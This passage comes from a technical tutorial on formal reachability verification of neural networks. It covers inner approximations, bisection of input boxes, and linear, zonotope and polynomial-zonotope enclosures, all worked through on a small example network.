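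The inputs in such a proof need not form a box. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a method that bounds each output inequality from below by a linear function of the inputs. Wherever these linear functions satisfy the inequalities, the network must satisfy them too, so the method obtains a polytope of inputs that all reach the region. The example network shows how much this can gain. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z,

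y1 = h1 + h2 ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1.

Every input with x1 ≥ 0.9 therefore reaches C. This strip contains about 95% of the inputs that reach C, while the small box above contains just over 1%.

### Targets too thin to hit

Some targets have no interior. For example, an engineer might ask whether a controller can output one exact pair of commands, which is a single point in the output space. No output box of positive width fits inside a point, and a random search will almost never hit it. One can still prove that some input reaches the target without knowing exactly which input does.

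For a single output, the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that the network reaches a given value. If a continuous function is below t at one input and above t at another, it equals t somewhere on the line segment between them. The example network gives y1 = 0 at (0, 0) and y1 = 2 at (1, 0), so some input between them gives y1 = √2. The same argument works for any target described by one linear equation c·y = d, because one can treat c·y as a single output.

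For several outputs, we can use Miranda's theorem, which pairs each output with a different input. For each pair, the input box has two opposite faces, where the paired input takes its lowest and highest values. If every output is at or below its target value on one of its two faces and at or above it on the other, then some point in the box gives all the target values at once. Interval arithmetic can check this condition because each face is itself a box.

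To show that the network reaches the target point (1, 0.3), we can use the box where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.05 and 0.25. Bounds on the first layer show that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay positive there, so y1 = 2·x1 and y2 = 2·x2. On the two faces where x1 is fixed, y1 is 0.8 and 1.2. On the two faces where x2 is fixed, y2 is 0.1 and 0.5. The target lies between these values in both coordinates, so the network reaches it. Without the simplification to 2·x1, layer-by-layer bounds for y1 would be [0.6, 1] and [1, 1.4] on the two faces, and the proof would only just succeed because both intervals touch the target value of 1.

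If the network has more inputs than outputs, one can fix the extra inputs at chosen values. If it has fewer inputs than outputs, the outputs from a box of inputs cannot cover a neighbourhood of a target point, so this test does not apply.

The interval Newton method can prove either that a solution exists or that none does. For one variable, it looks for solutions of g(x) = 0 in a given interval. Let m be the midpoint of that interval, and let G be an interval that contains all slopes of g there and excludes zero. The method computes the interval N = m − g(m)/G, which contains any solution in the original interval. If N lies inside the original interval, there is exactly one solution there, and if the two intervals have no common point, there is none.

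For example, suppose we want to know whether x² − x equals 4 for some x between 2 and 3. Here g(x) = x² − x − 4, the midpoint is 2.5, g(2.5) = −0.25, and the slopes lie between 3 and 5. This gives N ≈ [2.55, 2.58]. Because N lies inside [2, 3], there is exactly one solution in [2, 3], and it lies in N, which is about thirty times narrower. For several variables, a matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope.

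### Inner approximations

In the Miranda example, the values on the faces meet the theorem's conditions for any target with y1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and y2 between 0.1 and 0.5, so the network reaches every point of that box. The box is an inner approximation, which is a set that certainly lies inside the reachable set. If an inner approximation overlaps a region, the network can reach that region. Comparing an inner approximation with an enclosure also limits how far the enclosure can extend beyond the reachable set.

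Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, compute inner approximations from bounds on slopes. Their first example is again x² − x for x between 2 and 3. The value at the midpoint is 3.75, and the slope is between 3 and 5. Each end is 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function changes by at least 1.5 and at most 2.5 on each side. This gives [2.25, 5.25] as an inner approximation and [1.25, 6.25] as an enclosure. The true range is [2, 6].

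For a function of several inputs, adding up the smallest guaranteed change from each input gives the inner approximation, and adding up the largest possible changes gives the enclosure. An input whose slope might be zero adds nothing to the inner approximation.

When a network has several outputs, the enclosures of each output combine into a box that contains every reachable point, but the inner approximations may combine into a box that includes unreachable points. In the example network, y1 takes every value from 0 to 2 and y2 every value from −2 to 2, yet no input produces (0.25, 1.5). Goubault and Putot solve this by assigning each input to one output. The inputs assigned to an output must be able to produce every value in its range, whatever values the other inputs take. If this holds for all outputs, a fixed-point argument proves that the network reaches every point in the box formed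 by these ranges. To compute each range, Goubault and Putot subtract the largest possible effect of the other inputs from the smallest guaranteed effect of the assigned ones. If the result is negative, the inner approximation is empty.

Goubault and Putot's *RINO* applies this to systems that a neural network controls over time. In one benchmark, a network with two hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons drives a car for 75 steps. The inner approximation for the car's final position runs from −0.825 to −0.730 and the enclosure from −0.871 to −0.683, so the guaranteed part is about half as wide as the enclosure. In TORA, a benchmark with four state variables, two of the four inner approximations were empty, so they don't show whether the system can reach a region.

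The intermediate value theorem and Miranda's theorem require only continuity, so they apply directly to ReLU networks. The interval Newton method and the slope-based inner approximations assume derivatives, which a ReLU lacks at zero, and RINO handles sigmoid and tanh networks, not ReLU networks. On an input box where no ReLU switches, the network is affine and therefore differentiable.

Where ReLUs switch, both methods can still be used by replacing derivatives with bounds on slopes, but the results may be poor. Over the input square of the example network, the slope of y1 ranges from 0 to 2 in the direction of x1 and from −1 to 1 in the direction of x2. Both ranges include zero, so the inner approximation contains only the value at the centre, y1 = 0, although y1 takes every value up to 2.

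ReLU networks allow another kind of inner approximation. If the input set is a box, the reachable set is a union of polytopes, one for each piece of the box on which no ReLU switches. Any selection of these polytopes lies inside the reachable set. Because there can be too many to compute, *UR4NNV* (2024) proposes using an inner approximation to prove violations. In the example network, computing the outputs for the right-hand triangle of inputs is enough to prove that the network reaches C.

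## Splitting the input box until the question is settled

Interval arithmetic left regions A and D of the example network undecided because it bounds y1 by 4, when the true maximum is 2. We can use the same arithmetic but cut the input box in two, compute an output box for each half, and test both against the region. By inclusion monotonicity, the new output boxes are never looser than the original. They are usually tighter, because the dependency problem combines values from different inputs, and those inputs are closer together in a smaller box. Several small output boxes can also follow a sloping edge of the reachable set more closely than a single box can.

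### The search

Xiang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in their 2018 paper. They modelled it on the Moore-Skelboe algorithm, a method from the 1970s that finds the range of a function by repeatedly bisecting boxes. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the output box of the whole input box and put the pair on a list.
2. Take a pair from the list. If the output box misses the region, drop the pair.
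3. If it overlaps the region and the input box is wider than a tolerance ε, bisect the input box, compute an output box for each half, and put both on the list.
4. If it overlaps the region and the input box is no wider than ε, stop and return "uncertain".
5. If the list is empty, return "safe".

When the algorithm returns "safe", the verdict "avoided" is sound, because the dropped boxes together cover the whole input box and none of them contains an input whose output lies in the region. If the input set is not a box, the algorithm starts from a box around the set and discards any half that lies entirely outside the set.

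The algorithm never returns "reached", even if half of all inputs reach the region. It bisects down to the tolerance and stops without settling the question. In ReluVal, Wang and colleagues address this by running the network on a sample input from each undecided box, by default its midpoint. If the output lies in the region, that input is a witness and the search stops. A user can also let the search continue, to separate the parts of the input box that certainly avoid the region from those that contain a witness.

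When the region is avoided, the search processes the same total number of boxes in any order, provided that the choice of cut depends only on the box, because every undecided box must eventually be cut. Order does affect how soon the search finds a witness, if there is one, and how much memory it uses. Taking the newest box first keeps the list short, while taking the oldest first can fill it with all the boxes produced by the same number of cuts.

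An alternative is a uniform partition, which fixes a grid in advance and evaluates every cell. It does as much work on inputs whose outputs lie far from the region as on inputs whose outputs come close to it.

### Regions A, D and C

Consider a piece of the example network's input square in which x1 is at most b and x2 runs from c to d. If b + d and b − c are both at least zero, interval arithmetic gives the upper bound

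y1 ≤ (b + d) + (b − c) = 2b + (d − c).

This is twice the largest x1 plus the width of the x2 range. For the whole square it is 2 + 2 = 4.

Region A requires y1 ≥ 3.5. Bisecting x2 gives two pieces with an x2 range of width 1. The upper bound on y1 falls to 3 on both, so the search ends after evaluating 3 boxes. If we bisect x1 first, the left half has a bound of 2 and is ruled out, but the right half still has a bound of 4. Bisecting the right half's x2 range then rules out the rest, after 5 boxes. Bisecting only x1 would never finish the search, because the piece next to the edge x1 = 1 keeps its bound of 4 however thin it becomes.

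For a region y1 ≥ t with t above 2, cutting only x2 succeeds once the pieces are narrower than t − 2. Region D has t = 2.5. Pieces of width 0.5 are not narrow enough, because their bound of exactly 2.5 still touches the region. The search has to go on to width 0.25, which means 8 final pieces and 15 boxes in all, counting the larger ones along the way. (Anyone who knew this in advance could cut x2 into five slices of width 0.4 and evaluate only those.)

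The table compares this with two methods that use no information about which coordinate to cut. One always bisects the longest side, choosing x1 when the sides are equal. The other uses a uniform grid of squares and halves their sides until every cell misses the region.

| Region | Boxes, cutting x2 only | Boxes, longest side first | Cells in the uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 ≥ 3.5 (A) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
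| y1 ≥ 2.5 (D) | 15 | 29 | 64 |
| y1 ≥ 2.1 | 63 | 125 | 1,024 |
| y1 ≥ 2.01 | 511 | 1,021 | 65,536 |

The grid is no worse than the search on the easiest region, but it needs 64 times as many boxes as the longest-side rule on the hardest.

Region C (y1 ≥ 1.8) can be reached, so the search has to find a witness. Cutting only x2 will not find one, because every midpoint then has x1 = 0, where y1 equals the absolute value of x2 and never exceeds 1. Cutting x1 instead and following the right-hand piece each time gives the midpoints (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0), (0.875, 0) and (0.9375, 0). The last one is a witness, with y1 = 1.875.

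### When the search ends

Even without a tolerance, the search always ends if the reachable set and the region are a positive distance apart. To prove this, let δ be that distance, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. Let K be the product of the infinity norms of the network's weight matrices, which is the earlier bound on how much the network can widen a box.

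If a piece of the input box is narrower than δ/K, its output box is narrower than δ and contains at least one true output f(x). Every point in that output box differs from f(x) by less than δ in each coordinate, so it is too close to f(x) to lie in the region. The search therefore drops every such piece.

The pieces become that narrow if the search always bisects the longest side. Suppose a piece has n sides and width w. As long as some side is longer than w/2, the next cut reduces such a side to w/2 or less. There are at most n such sides, so n cuts at least halve the width. Every chain of cuts is therefore finite, and so is the whole search. The argument requires a rule that eventually cuts every side that needs it, which is why cutting only x1 could fail for region A.

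For region B, the distance δ is 0.25 and K is 4, so the search discards every piece narrower than 1/16. Bisection can therefore rule out B without folding B into the last layer.

The same argument shows that the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues returns "safe" whenever ε is smaller than δ/K. In practice, nobody knows δ beforehand. Xiang and colleagues suggest rerunning the algorithm with a smaller ε after an "uncertain" result.

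The search also ends if the reachable set enters the interior of the region, provided it does not postpone any box forever. In that case, some input x has an output in the interior. Once the box around x is small enough, all its outputs lie in the region, including the output at its midpoint.

The remaining case is a reachable set that only touches the region's boundary. For example, the network avoids the region y1 > 2 because y1 is never above 2, but each piece next to the edge x1 = 1 has the upper bound 2 + (d − c), which is above 2 for any positive width. The search never drops these pieces and never finds a witness, so it runs forever. If the region is y1 ≥ 2 instead, the correct answer is "reached", because every input with x1 = 1 gives y1 = 2. The search still runs forever, because it tests only midpoints and none of them lies on the edge. Testing corners as well would find a witness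 in this instance. Bisection with plain interval arithmetic is therefore sound but not complete, and a search that would otherwise run forever needs a tolerance or a time limit to stop it and return "unknown".

### How many boxes it takes

The termination proof also gives a bound on the cost. Suppose the input box has n sides of length w, and the search halves all of them until the pieces are narrower than δ/K. It stops halving as soon as it passes that width, so each side ends up in at most 2wK/δ parts, and the number of final pieces is at most

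(2wK/δ)ⁿ.

Each bisection replaces one piece with two, so a search with p final pieces evaluates 2p − 1 boxes. The number of boxes can grow like (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the margin and n is the number of inputs, so halving the margin can multiply the work by 4 with two inputs and by 32 with five. Depth also affects the work through K, which is a product over all layers and can be very large for a deep network.

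Wang and colleagues also prove that if one cuts every side of the input box into N equal parts and combines the output boxes, the excess width of the combined enclosure shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Their formula for this enclosure lists only N boxes, but a grid with N parts on each of n sides has Nⁿ cells, so the computation needed to reduce the excess grows much faster than N.

A search guided by the region often needs far fewer pieces than the bound allows. For region D, the bound allows 1,024 final pieces, while the longest-side rule needs 15. Small pieces are necessary only around inputs whose outputs come close to the region, and in the example these inputs lie along one edge of the square. The number of boxes needed to cover that edge grows in proportion to 1/δ, while the number of grid cells grows in proportion to 1/δ². If the outputs came equally close to the region everywhere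 in the square, the guided search would save nothing and would also have to check the larger boxes before splitting them.

### Choosing which side to cut

Cutting the longest side of the box is the simplest rule that guarantees termination. But an input's wide range does little to loosen the output bounds if that input hardly affects the output, so Wang and colleagues' ReluVal also bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input. It works backwards through the network, using the interval [0, 1] for the slope of any ReLU that might switch. It then multiplies each input's largest possible slope by the width of its range and cuts the input with the largest product.

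In their steering network, the output equals x + 2y, where the distance x has a range of width 2 and the angle y a range of width 4. The products are 2 and 8, so the rule cuts the angle. This is the better choice. It lowers the upper bound from 22 to 20, whereas cutting the distance lowers it only to 21. (A bound of 20 is enough if the limit permits an angle of exactly 20, and otherwise one more round of cuts is necessary.)

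The rule works badly in the example network. The largest slopes of y1 are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, and both inputs have ranges of width 2. The products are therefore 4 and 2, so the rule splits x1 first, but the cut that settles the question for region A is the one on x2. The rule measures how strongly an input can change the output, while the excess in the bound comes from x2, whose effects on the two hidden neurons cancel.

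A more direct rule is to try each cut and keep the best. Cutting x2 lowers the worst bound on y1 to 3, while cutting x1 leaves it at 4. With n inputs, this requires evaluating 2n boxes before every cut, so it saves time only if it avoids many later cuts. *BernBRS* (2026), a verifier for networks with polynomial activation functions, instead uses scores to predict which cut will help most, comparing cuts on inputs with cuts on neurons.

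### Inputs that push the output one way

An input does not need splitting if the slope of an output with respect to it is never negative in the box, because the output is then largest when that input is at its upper end. Wang and colleagues use this shortcut in ReluVal, replacing the input's range with its two end values.

For the example network, the shortcut finds the exact maximum of y1. The slope of y1 with respect to x1 is never negative, so y1 is largest at x1 = 1. With x1 fixed there, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0 and 2, so neither ReLU switches, and the slope of y1 with respect to x2 is 1 − 1 = 0. So y1 is constant along this edge, and running the network at (1, 0) gives its value, 2. This settles regions A and D without bisection, as well as the region y1 > 2, on which bisection runs forever.

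Wang and colleagues argue that an intermediate value can cause a violation only if one of the end values does. This is true for a region defined by a single linear inequality, if the quantity in that inequality always increases or always decreases as the input increases. It can fail for an intersection of half-spaces. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input moves across its range, neither end value puts the output between 0.4 and 0.6, but some value in between does. The shortcut can still be used to bound the quantity in each inequality separately.

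### Working on many boxes at once

Once the search has split a box, the halves can be checked independently, so different processors can work on them. But the work is uneven. Wang and colleagues found that a few threads often kept refining difficult pieces while most of the others sat idle. Starting a new thread for every piece would solve this but add a lot of overhead. ReluVal therefore identifies the parts of the search that are likely to go deepest and redistributes them among the threads.

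Graphics processors suit the problem even better, because every box needs the same calculation on different numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that takes a batch of boxes from the list, bounds them together, and puts the halves of the undecided ones back on the list. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. *BernBRS* also works in batches, starting with the pieces it estimates to be largest, and stops when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of pieces.

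Processing boxes in batches reduces the time per box but doesn't slow the growth in the number of boxes. With five inputs, a thousandfold speedup lets the method handle a margin about 4 times smaller in the same time, in the worst case.

### The first experiments

Xiang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 2018 on a network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of 10 neurons, all with random weights. Both inputs ranged from −5 to 5, the forbidden region contained all outputs with both coordinates at least 1, and the tolerance was 0.01. They compared the algorithm with their earlier method, which used a uniform partition.

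Their second test used a network trained to predict the position of the end of a robot arm from its two joint angles. Each angle ranged from 60 to 120 degrees, and the position had to stay inside a given rectangle. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) later used the same arm in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* to find a tight output range, with no given region to guide the search. They first ran the network on 1,000 inputs and drew a box around the outputs. The search then stopped cutting any piece whose output box lay inside this box, since such a piece could not widen the range.

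| Test | Uniform partition | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, proof of avoidance | 111,556 boxes, 294.37 s | 4,095 boxes, 21.45 s |
| Robot arm, proof of avoidance | 729 boxes | 15 boxes, 0.27 s |
| Robot arm, tight output range | 16,384 boxes, 4.43 s | 397 boxes, 0.14 s |

In the last test, both methods found the same output range. The times for the two robot-arm searches are not comparable, since they come from different papers and the search with 15 boxes took longer than the one with 397.

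The 2018 paper's claim that guided search needs about 3 to 7% of the computation is based on the random network, where guided search reduced the number of boxes to 3.67% and the time to 7.28%. The two percentages probably differ because the guided search's count of 4,095 boxes includes only the final pieces. With the boxes that were split to produce them, the total would be 8,189, and both methods would have taken about 2.6 milliseconds per box.

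These savings are little evidence of what to expect on other problems, because both networks have only two inputs and the comparison is with a uniform partition, which is a weak baseline. The number of pieces also depends on the region. On the robot arm, checking that the outputs stay inside a roomy rectangle took 15 pieces, while finding the tight range took 397.

The third test from 2018 used a network with more inputs, a small sigmoid network that classified handwritten digits in images of 20 by 20 pixels. After 512 bisections, the algorithm proved that changing the nine pixels in the top left corner by up to 0.5 each could not alter the label of an image of a "two". That count equals the number of pieces produced by halving each of the nine ranges once. Halving the ranges of all 400 pixels once would produce about 10¹²⁰ pieces. The researchers then proved the same result for all 5,000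 images, which was easier than it sounds because the corners of such images are usually blank.

### How current verifiers split inputs

Modern tools still use this search, but with better bounds and only after trying faster methods. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence for control problems in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. The tool first looks for a counterexample by gradient search over the whole input box. If that fails, it bounds the output once without splitting. If this is also inconclusive, it starts splitting the input box and repeats the search for counterexamples inside the pieces. If it runs out of time, it returns an inconclusive result.

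For each piece, the tool bounds the output with a linear function of the inputs, which is usually a much tighter bound than an interval. Smaller pieces tighten it further, partly because fewer ReLUs can switch inside them. The tool can also use the linear function to choose which input to cut, by multiplying the size of each input's coefficient by the width of its range and picking the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer this to cutting the longest side, though they note that it does not always help. For the five-input ACAS Xu benchmark, MathWorks documentation reproduces settings from the tool's developers, which use the simpler longest-side rule and batches of 1,000 boxes.

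The main alternative is to split on neurons, where one branch assumes that a ReLU's input is positive and the other that it is negative. *Closing the Loop* (2026) divides branching methods into these two families, input splits and neuron splits. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), input splitting grows exponentially, which makes it intractable for applications such as image classification, and many recent tools split on ReLUs instead.

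Tools differ in when they split inputs and when they split neurons. According to the teams' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and problems, and neurons for larger ReLU networks, with settings that depend on the benchmark. CORA splits inputs and neurons at once.

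Input splitting is practical up to about half a dozen inputs and becomes doubtful somewhere between ten and thirty, unless only a few of the inputs need cutting. Halving every input range once produces 32 pieces with five inputs and 32,768 with fifteen, and the larger number is still about one batch on a graphics processor. With the 30 inputs of the competition's sentence classifier, it produces about a billion. Among the competition's other benchmarks, ACAS Xu has five inputs, a set of control problems called cersyve has two to six, and the image classifiers have thousands.

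A large network can have few input ranges to cut, so its size matters less than one might expect. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that judges the generated image. Its largest version has 68 million parameters, but only five numbers control the image, so there are five ranges to cut. An image classifier can also have few ranges to cut if only a few pixels may change. In one benchmark for a classifier with 138 million parameters, the number of pixels that may change varies from one to all of them.

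## Enclosures that keep track of shared inputs

Splitting reduces the dependency problem by making the boxes smaller, but interval arithmetic still treats the hidden neurons in each box as independent. Another remedy is to store a formula for how each neuron's value depends on the inputs. When the next layer combines two neurons, terms that come from the same input can then cancel.

Affine layers are easy to handle this way because a weighted sum of linear formulas is also linear. If the input z of a ReLU is never negative in the current input box, the output has the same formula as z, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. If z can be either negative or positive, the neuron is unstable and its output has no exact linear formula. The methods in this section differ mainly in what they use instead.

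### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs. In their steering network, every ReLU stays active over the whole input range, so the hidden formulas 2x + 3y and x + y pass through unchanged. The method therefore gets the exact output formula, x + 2y, before substituting the input ranges.

Bounds pass through an affine layer by the same rule as in interval arithmetic, with lower and upper functions in place of numbers. To test a half-space c·y ≥ d, one treats c·y as an extra output and computes its upper function. If the largest value of this function over the input box is less than d, no input in the box gives an output in the half-space.

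At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the formula with the constants 0 and u, where u is the largest possible value of z. Both hidden neurons of the example network are unstable over the whole input square, so ReluVal's bounds for y1 are 0 and 4, no better than those of interval arithmetic. The formulas help only after splitting produces pieces with fewer unstable neurons.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, removed this weakness in a successor called Neurify. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This gives the upper bound

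ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Neurify's lower bound is the parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l). Both bounds are still linear in the inputs. Each differs from the ReLU by at most −ul/(u − l), whereas the constant upper bound can be off by u.

In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both hidden neurons, so the lines are z/2 + 1 and z/2. Adding the upper bounds of h1 and h2 gives

y1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

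The input x2 cancels, and the bound of 3 excludes region A (y1 ≥ 3.5) without splitting. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the two lines removed on average 59.64% more of the excess than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

Neurify's formulas still miss some cancellation. Suppose the region is y1 + y2 ≥ 4.5. The formulas give y1 ≤ x1 + 2 and y2 ≤ x2 + 1, so the sum could be as large as 5. But y1 + y2 = 2·h1, which is at most 4. The neuron h2 cancels in the exact sum because its weight is positive in y1 and equally negative in y2. Neurify uses h2's upper line to bound y1 and its lower line to bound y2, so the gap between the lines remains in the bound on the sum.

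The solution is to start from the quantity in question and work backwards, choosing a line for each neuron only after collecting its total weight. This continues through the whole network what folding the region does in the last layer. An upper bound on c·y takes four steps:

1. Write c·y as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with a lower line az if its weight is negative. Replace each stable neuron with z or 0.
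3. Write each z in terms of the neurons in the previous layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, then take the maximum over the input box.

Two widely used methods that work this way are CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*).

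The lower line az is sound for any slope a between 0 and 1. Neurify uses a = u/(u − l), which minimises the largest error. CROWN uses a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example network, a slope of 0 gives the exact lower bound, y1 ≥ 0. Neurify's slope of 1/2 gives only y1 ≥ x1 ≥ −1, and CROWN's slope of 1 gives only y1 ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2.

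The best slope depends on the question. A slope of 0 also excludes region B, because y2 − y1 = −2·h2 is then at most 0, while every point of B has y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5. But the proof that every input with x1 ≥ 0.9 reaches region C used a slope of 1. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) notes that later work on CROWN therefore optimises the slopes by gradient descent. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

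Checking region D (y1 ≥ 2.5) still requires splitting, since the upper bound on y1 is 3. The table shows how many boxes the search must evaluate with each kind of bound under the longest-side rule.

| Region | Boxes with interval arithmetic | Boxes with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≥ 3.5 (A) | 5 | 1 |
| y1 ≥ 2.5 (D) | 29 | 9 |
| y1 ≥ 2.1 | 125 | 25 |
| y1 ≥ 2.01 | 1,021 | 53 |

Linear bounds are exact on any piece where no ReLU switches. Along the edge x1 = 1, where y1 is largest, the search soon refines only the pieces at the two corners. Halving the margin then adds about 8 boxes, whereas it doubles the total number of boxes with interval arithmetic.

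These bounds require more computation than intervals. For a network with m layers of n neurons, interval arithmetic takes on the order of mn² operations, and Zhang and colleagues give m²n³ for CROWN. They tested CROWN on a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, with 1,024 neurons per layer. They measured how far every pixel value could change before the method could no longer prove that one randomly chosen other class would not overtake the original class. For CROWN, this limit averaged 0.00169 and took about 17 seconds per image to compute on one processor thread. For Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same parallel lines as Neurify, it averaged 0.00134 and took 9 seconds.

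### Zonotopes

A zonotope stores the dependence on the inputs in a different form. It is the set of all points

c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + … + βq·gq,

where c is the centre, the vectors g1 to gq are its generators, and each factor βi can take any value between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes. If two coordinates share a factor, they vary together.

An affine layer maps c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg, and the result is exact. In the earlier example of a square rotated by 45 degrees eight times, interval arithmetic ended with a box of radius 16, while a zonotope ends with the original square.

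For an unstable ReLU, the usual zonotope method encloses the graph in the band between Neurify's two parallel lines. It replaces the neuron with

λz + μ + μβ, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here β is a new factor that no other neuron uses yet. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) built the verifier DeepZ on such approximations in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ also handles tanh and the sigmoid function, with λ set to the smaller of the slopes at l and u. The difference between the function and λz then never decreases from l to u, so its extreme values are at l and u, which makes the band easy to compute.

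In the example network, λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. Writing β3 and β4 for the new factors, the outputs are

y1 = 1 + x1 + β3/2 + β4/2 and y2 = x2 + β3/2 − β4/2.

The inputs x1 and x2 run from −1 to 1, so they serve as the first two factors. The result is an octagon with centre (1, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2).

The smallest value of a·y over a zonotope is a·c minus the sum of |a·g| over all generators g, since each factor can take its worst value independently. The zonotope therefore misses the half-space a·y ≤ b exactly when

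a·c − (sum of |a·g| over the generators) > b.

To test region A, we write it as −y1 ≤ −3.5, so a = (−1, 0) and b = −3.5. Then a·c = −1 and the sum is 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Subtracting the sum from a·c gives −3, which is greater than −3.5, so the zonotope misses A. The same calculation shows that y1 lies between −1 and 3. Koller and colleagues apply this test to a region's inequalities one at a time.

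Each unstable neuron adds a generator, and every later layer multiplies all the generators by its weight matrix. If most neurons are unstable, this again takes on the order of m²n³ operations. Graphics processors are well suited to these matrix multiplications. One pass through the network produces a zonotope that can be tested against many half-spaces, while CROWN needs a new backward pass for each. The shared factors also connect outputs to inputs, so a tool can use them to shrink the input box.

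### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, but reachable sets often have dents or curved-looking edges. A polynomial zonotope can follow such shapes because some of its generators are multiplied by products of factors, such as β1³β2, instead of a single factor. Affine layers are exact for polynomial zonotopes too.

Kochdumper and colleagues replace an unstable ReLU with a parabola and add the error as a new factor. One of their parabolas is

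g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)²,

which touches the ReLU at l with slope 0 and meets it again at u. According to the paper, it is very precise when |l| and u are similar and less so when one is much larger. For the example network it is (z + 2)²/8, and the ReLU lies at most 1/2 below it. The gap between Neurify's lines is twice as large. Adding the two hidden neurons gives

y1 ≤ x1 + (x1² + x2²)/4 + 1 ≤ 2.5.

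This only touches region D, so the test still returns "unknown", but it would exclude any region y1 ≥ t with t above 2.5.

Exact bounds of a polynomial zonotope are too hard to compute for every neuron, so Kochdumper and colleagues first enclose it in an ordinary zonotope. They replace each product of factors with a new independent factor, which ranges from 0 to 1 if every power in the product is even and from −1 to 1 otherwise. The half-space test for zonotopes then applies.

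Squaring makes the representation grow quickly. The square of a sum of 100 terms contains up to 5,050 different products, and the next layer would square the result. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore merge generators after each layer or switch from parabolas to straight lines. On the ACAS Xu networks, they used parabolas for the first two layers and lines for the rest.

They also compared several enclosures visually, on tiny random networks with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. In their plots, polynomial zonotopes follow the dents in the reachable set, while zonotopes and star sets (another convex representation) fill them in. Their main proposed application is systems that a network controls over many time steps, where the excess from one step enters the next.

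### Why tools combine enclosures

A more elaborate enclosure does not always lie inside a simpler one. In the example network, the zonotope excludes the point (4, 0), which is in the interval box, but includes (−1, 0), which is not. ReLU outputs are never negative, so y1 = h1 + h2 cannot be negative either, but the zonotope includes negative values of y1 because the band around an unstable ReLU extends below zero. The zonotope also contains (0, 1), a point of region B, although interval arithmetic ruled out B by folding the region into the last layer.

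| Method | Bounds on y1 | Regions excluded without splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 | B |
| Symbolic intervals in ReluVal | 0 to 4 | B |
| Parallel lines in Neurify | −1 to 3 | A |
| Backward linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 3 | A, B |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | A |
| Polynomial zonotope | −1 to 2.5 | A |

(The table assumes that every method folds the region into the last layer.)

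If two enclosures both contain the reachable set, so does their intersection. Using the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each neuron adds almost no computation. For y1, combining the box and zonotope bounds gives the interval [0, 3].

It is best to combine the box and the zonotope inside the network. Intersecting their output sets would not exclude B, because the point (0, 1) lies in both. In the hidden layer, however, the zonotope's lower bound for h2 is −1 and the box's is 0. Using 0 as the lower bound is enough to prove that y2 never exceeds y1, which excludes B.

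At each layer, Meyer computes an enclosure for every run of consecutive layers that ends there, then intersects these enclosures. When only the inputs are uncertain, a symbolic method often does better than his slope-based one. But when the weights were uncertain too, his method gave tighter bounds in his experiments and used less time and memory.

### The boxes that remain inside

All these methods still depend on a box around every hidden layer. The bounds l and u determine whether a neuron is unstable and, if it is, which lines or parabola to use. If the first layer of the example network had the looser bounds −4 and 4, the upper line would be z/2 + 2, and the upper bound on y1 would rise from 3 to 5, which is worse than interval arithmetic gives with the tighter bounds.

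Interval arithmetic gives exact values of l and u in the first layer. In deeper layers it makes the range from l to u too wide, so the lines get steadily worse. Wang and colleagues criticise an early method by Ehlers because it took l and u from plain interval arithmetic and so lost much of the benefit of its linear constraints.

CROWN avoids the problem by running its backward procedure for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. DeepPoly keeps an interval alongside each neuron's linear bounds, and Kochdumper and colleagues compute an interval from the polynomial zonotope before each activation. A tool designer can save time by using a faster method to compute the intervals in some layers, but the linear bounds in those layers will be looser.

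### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

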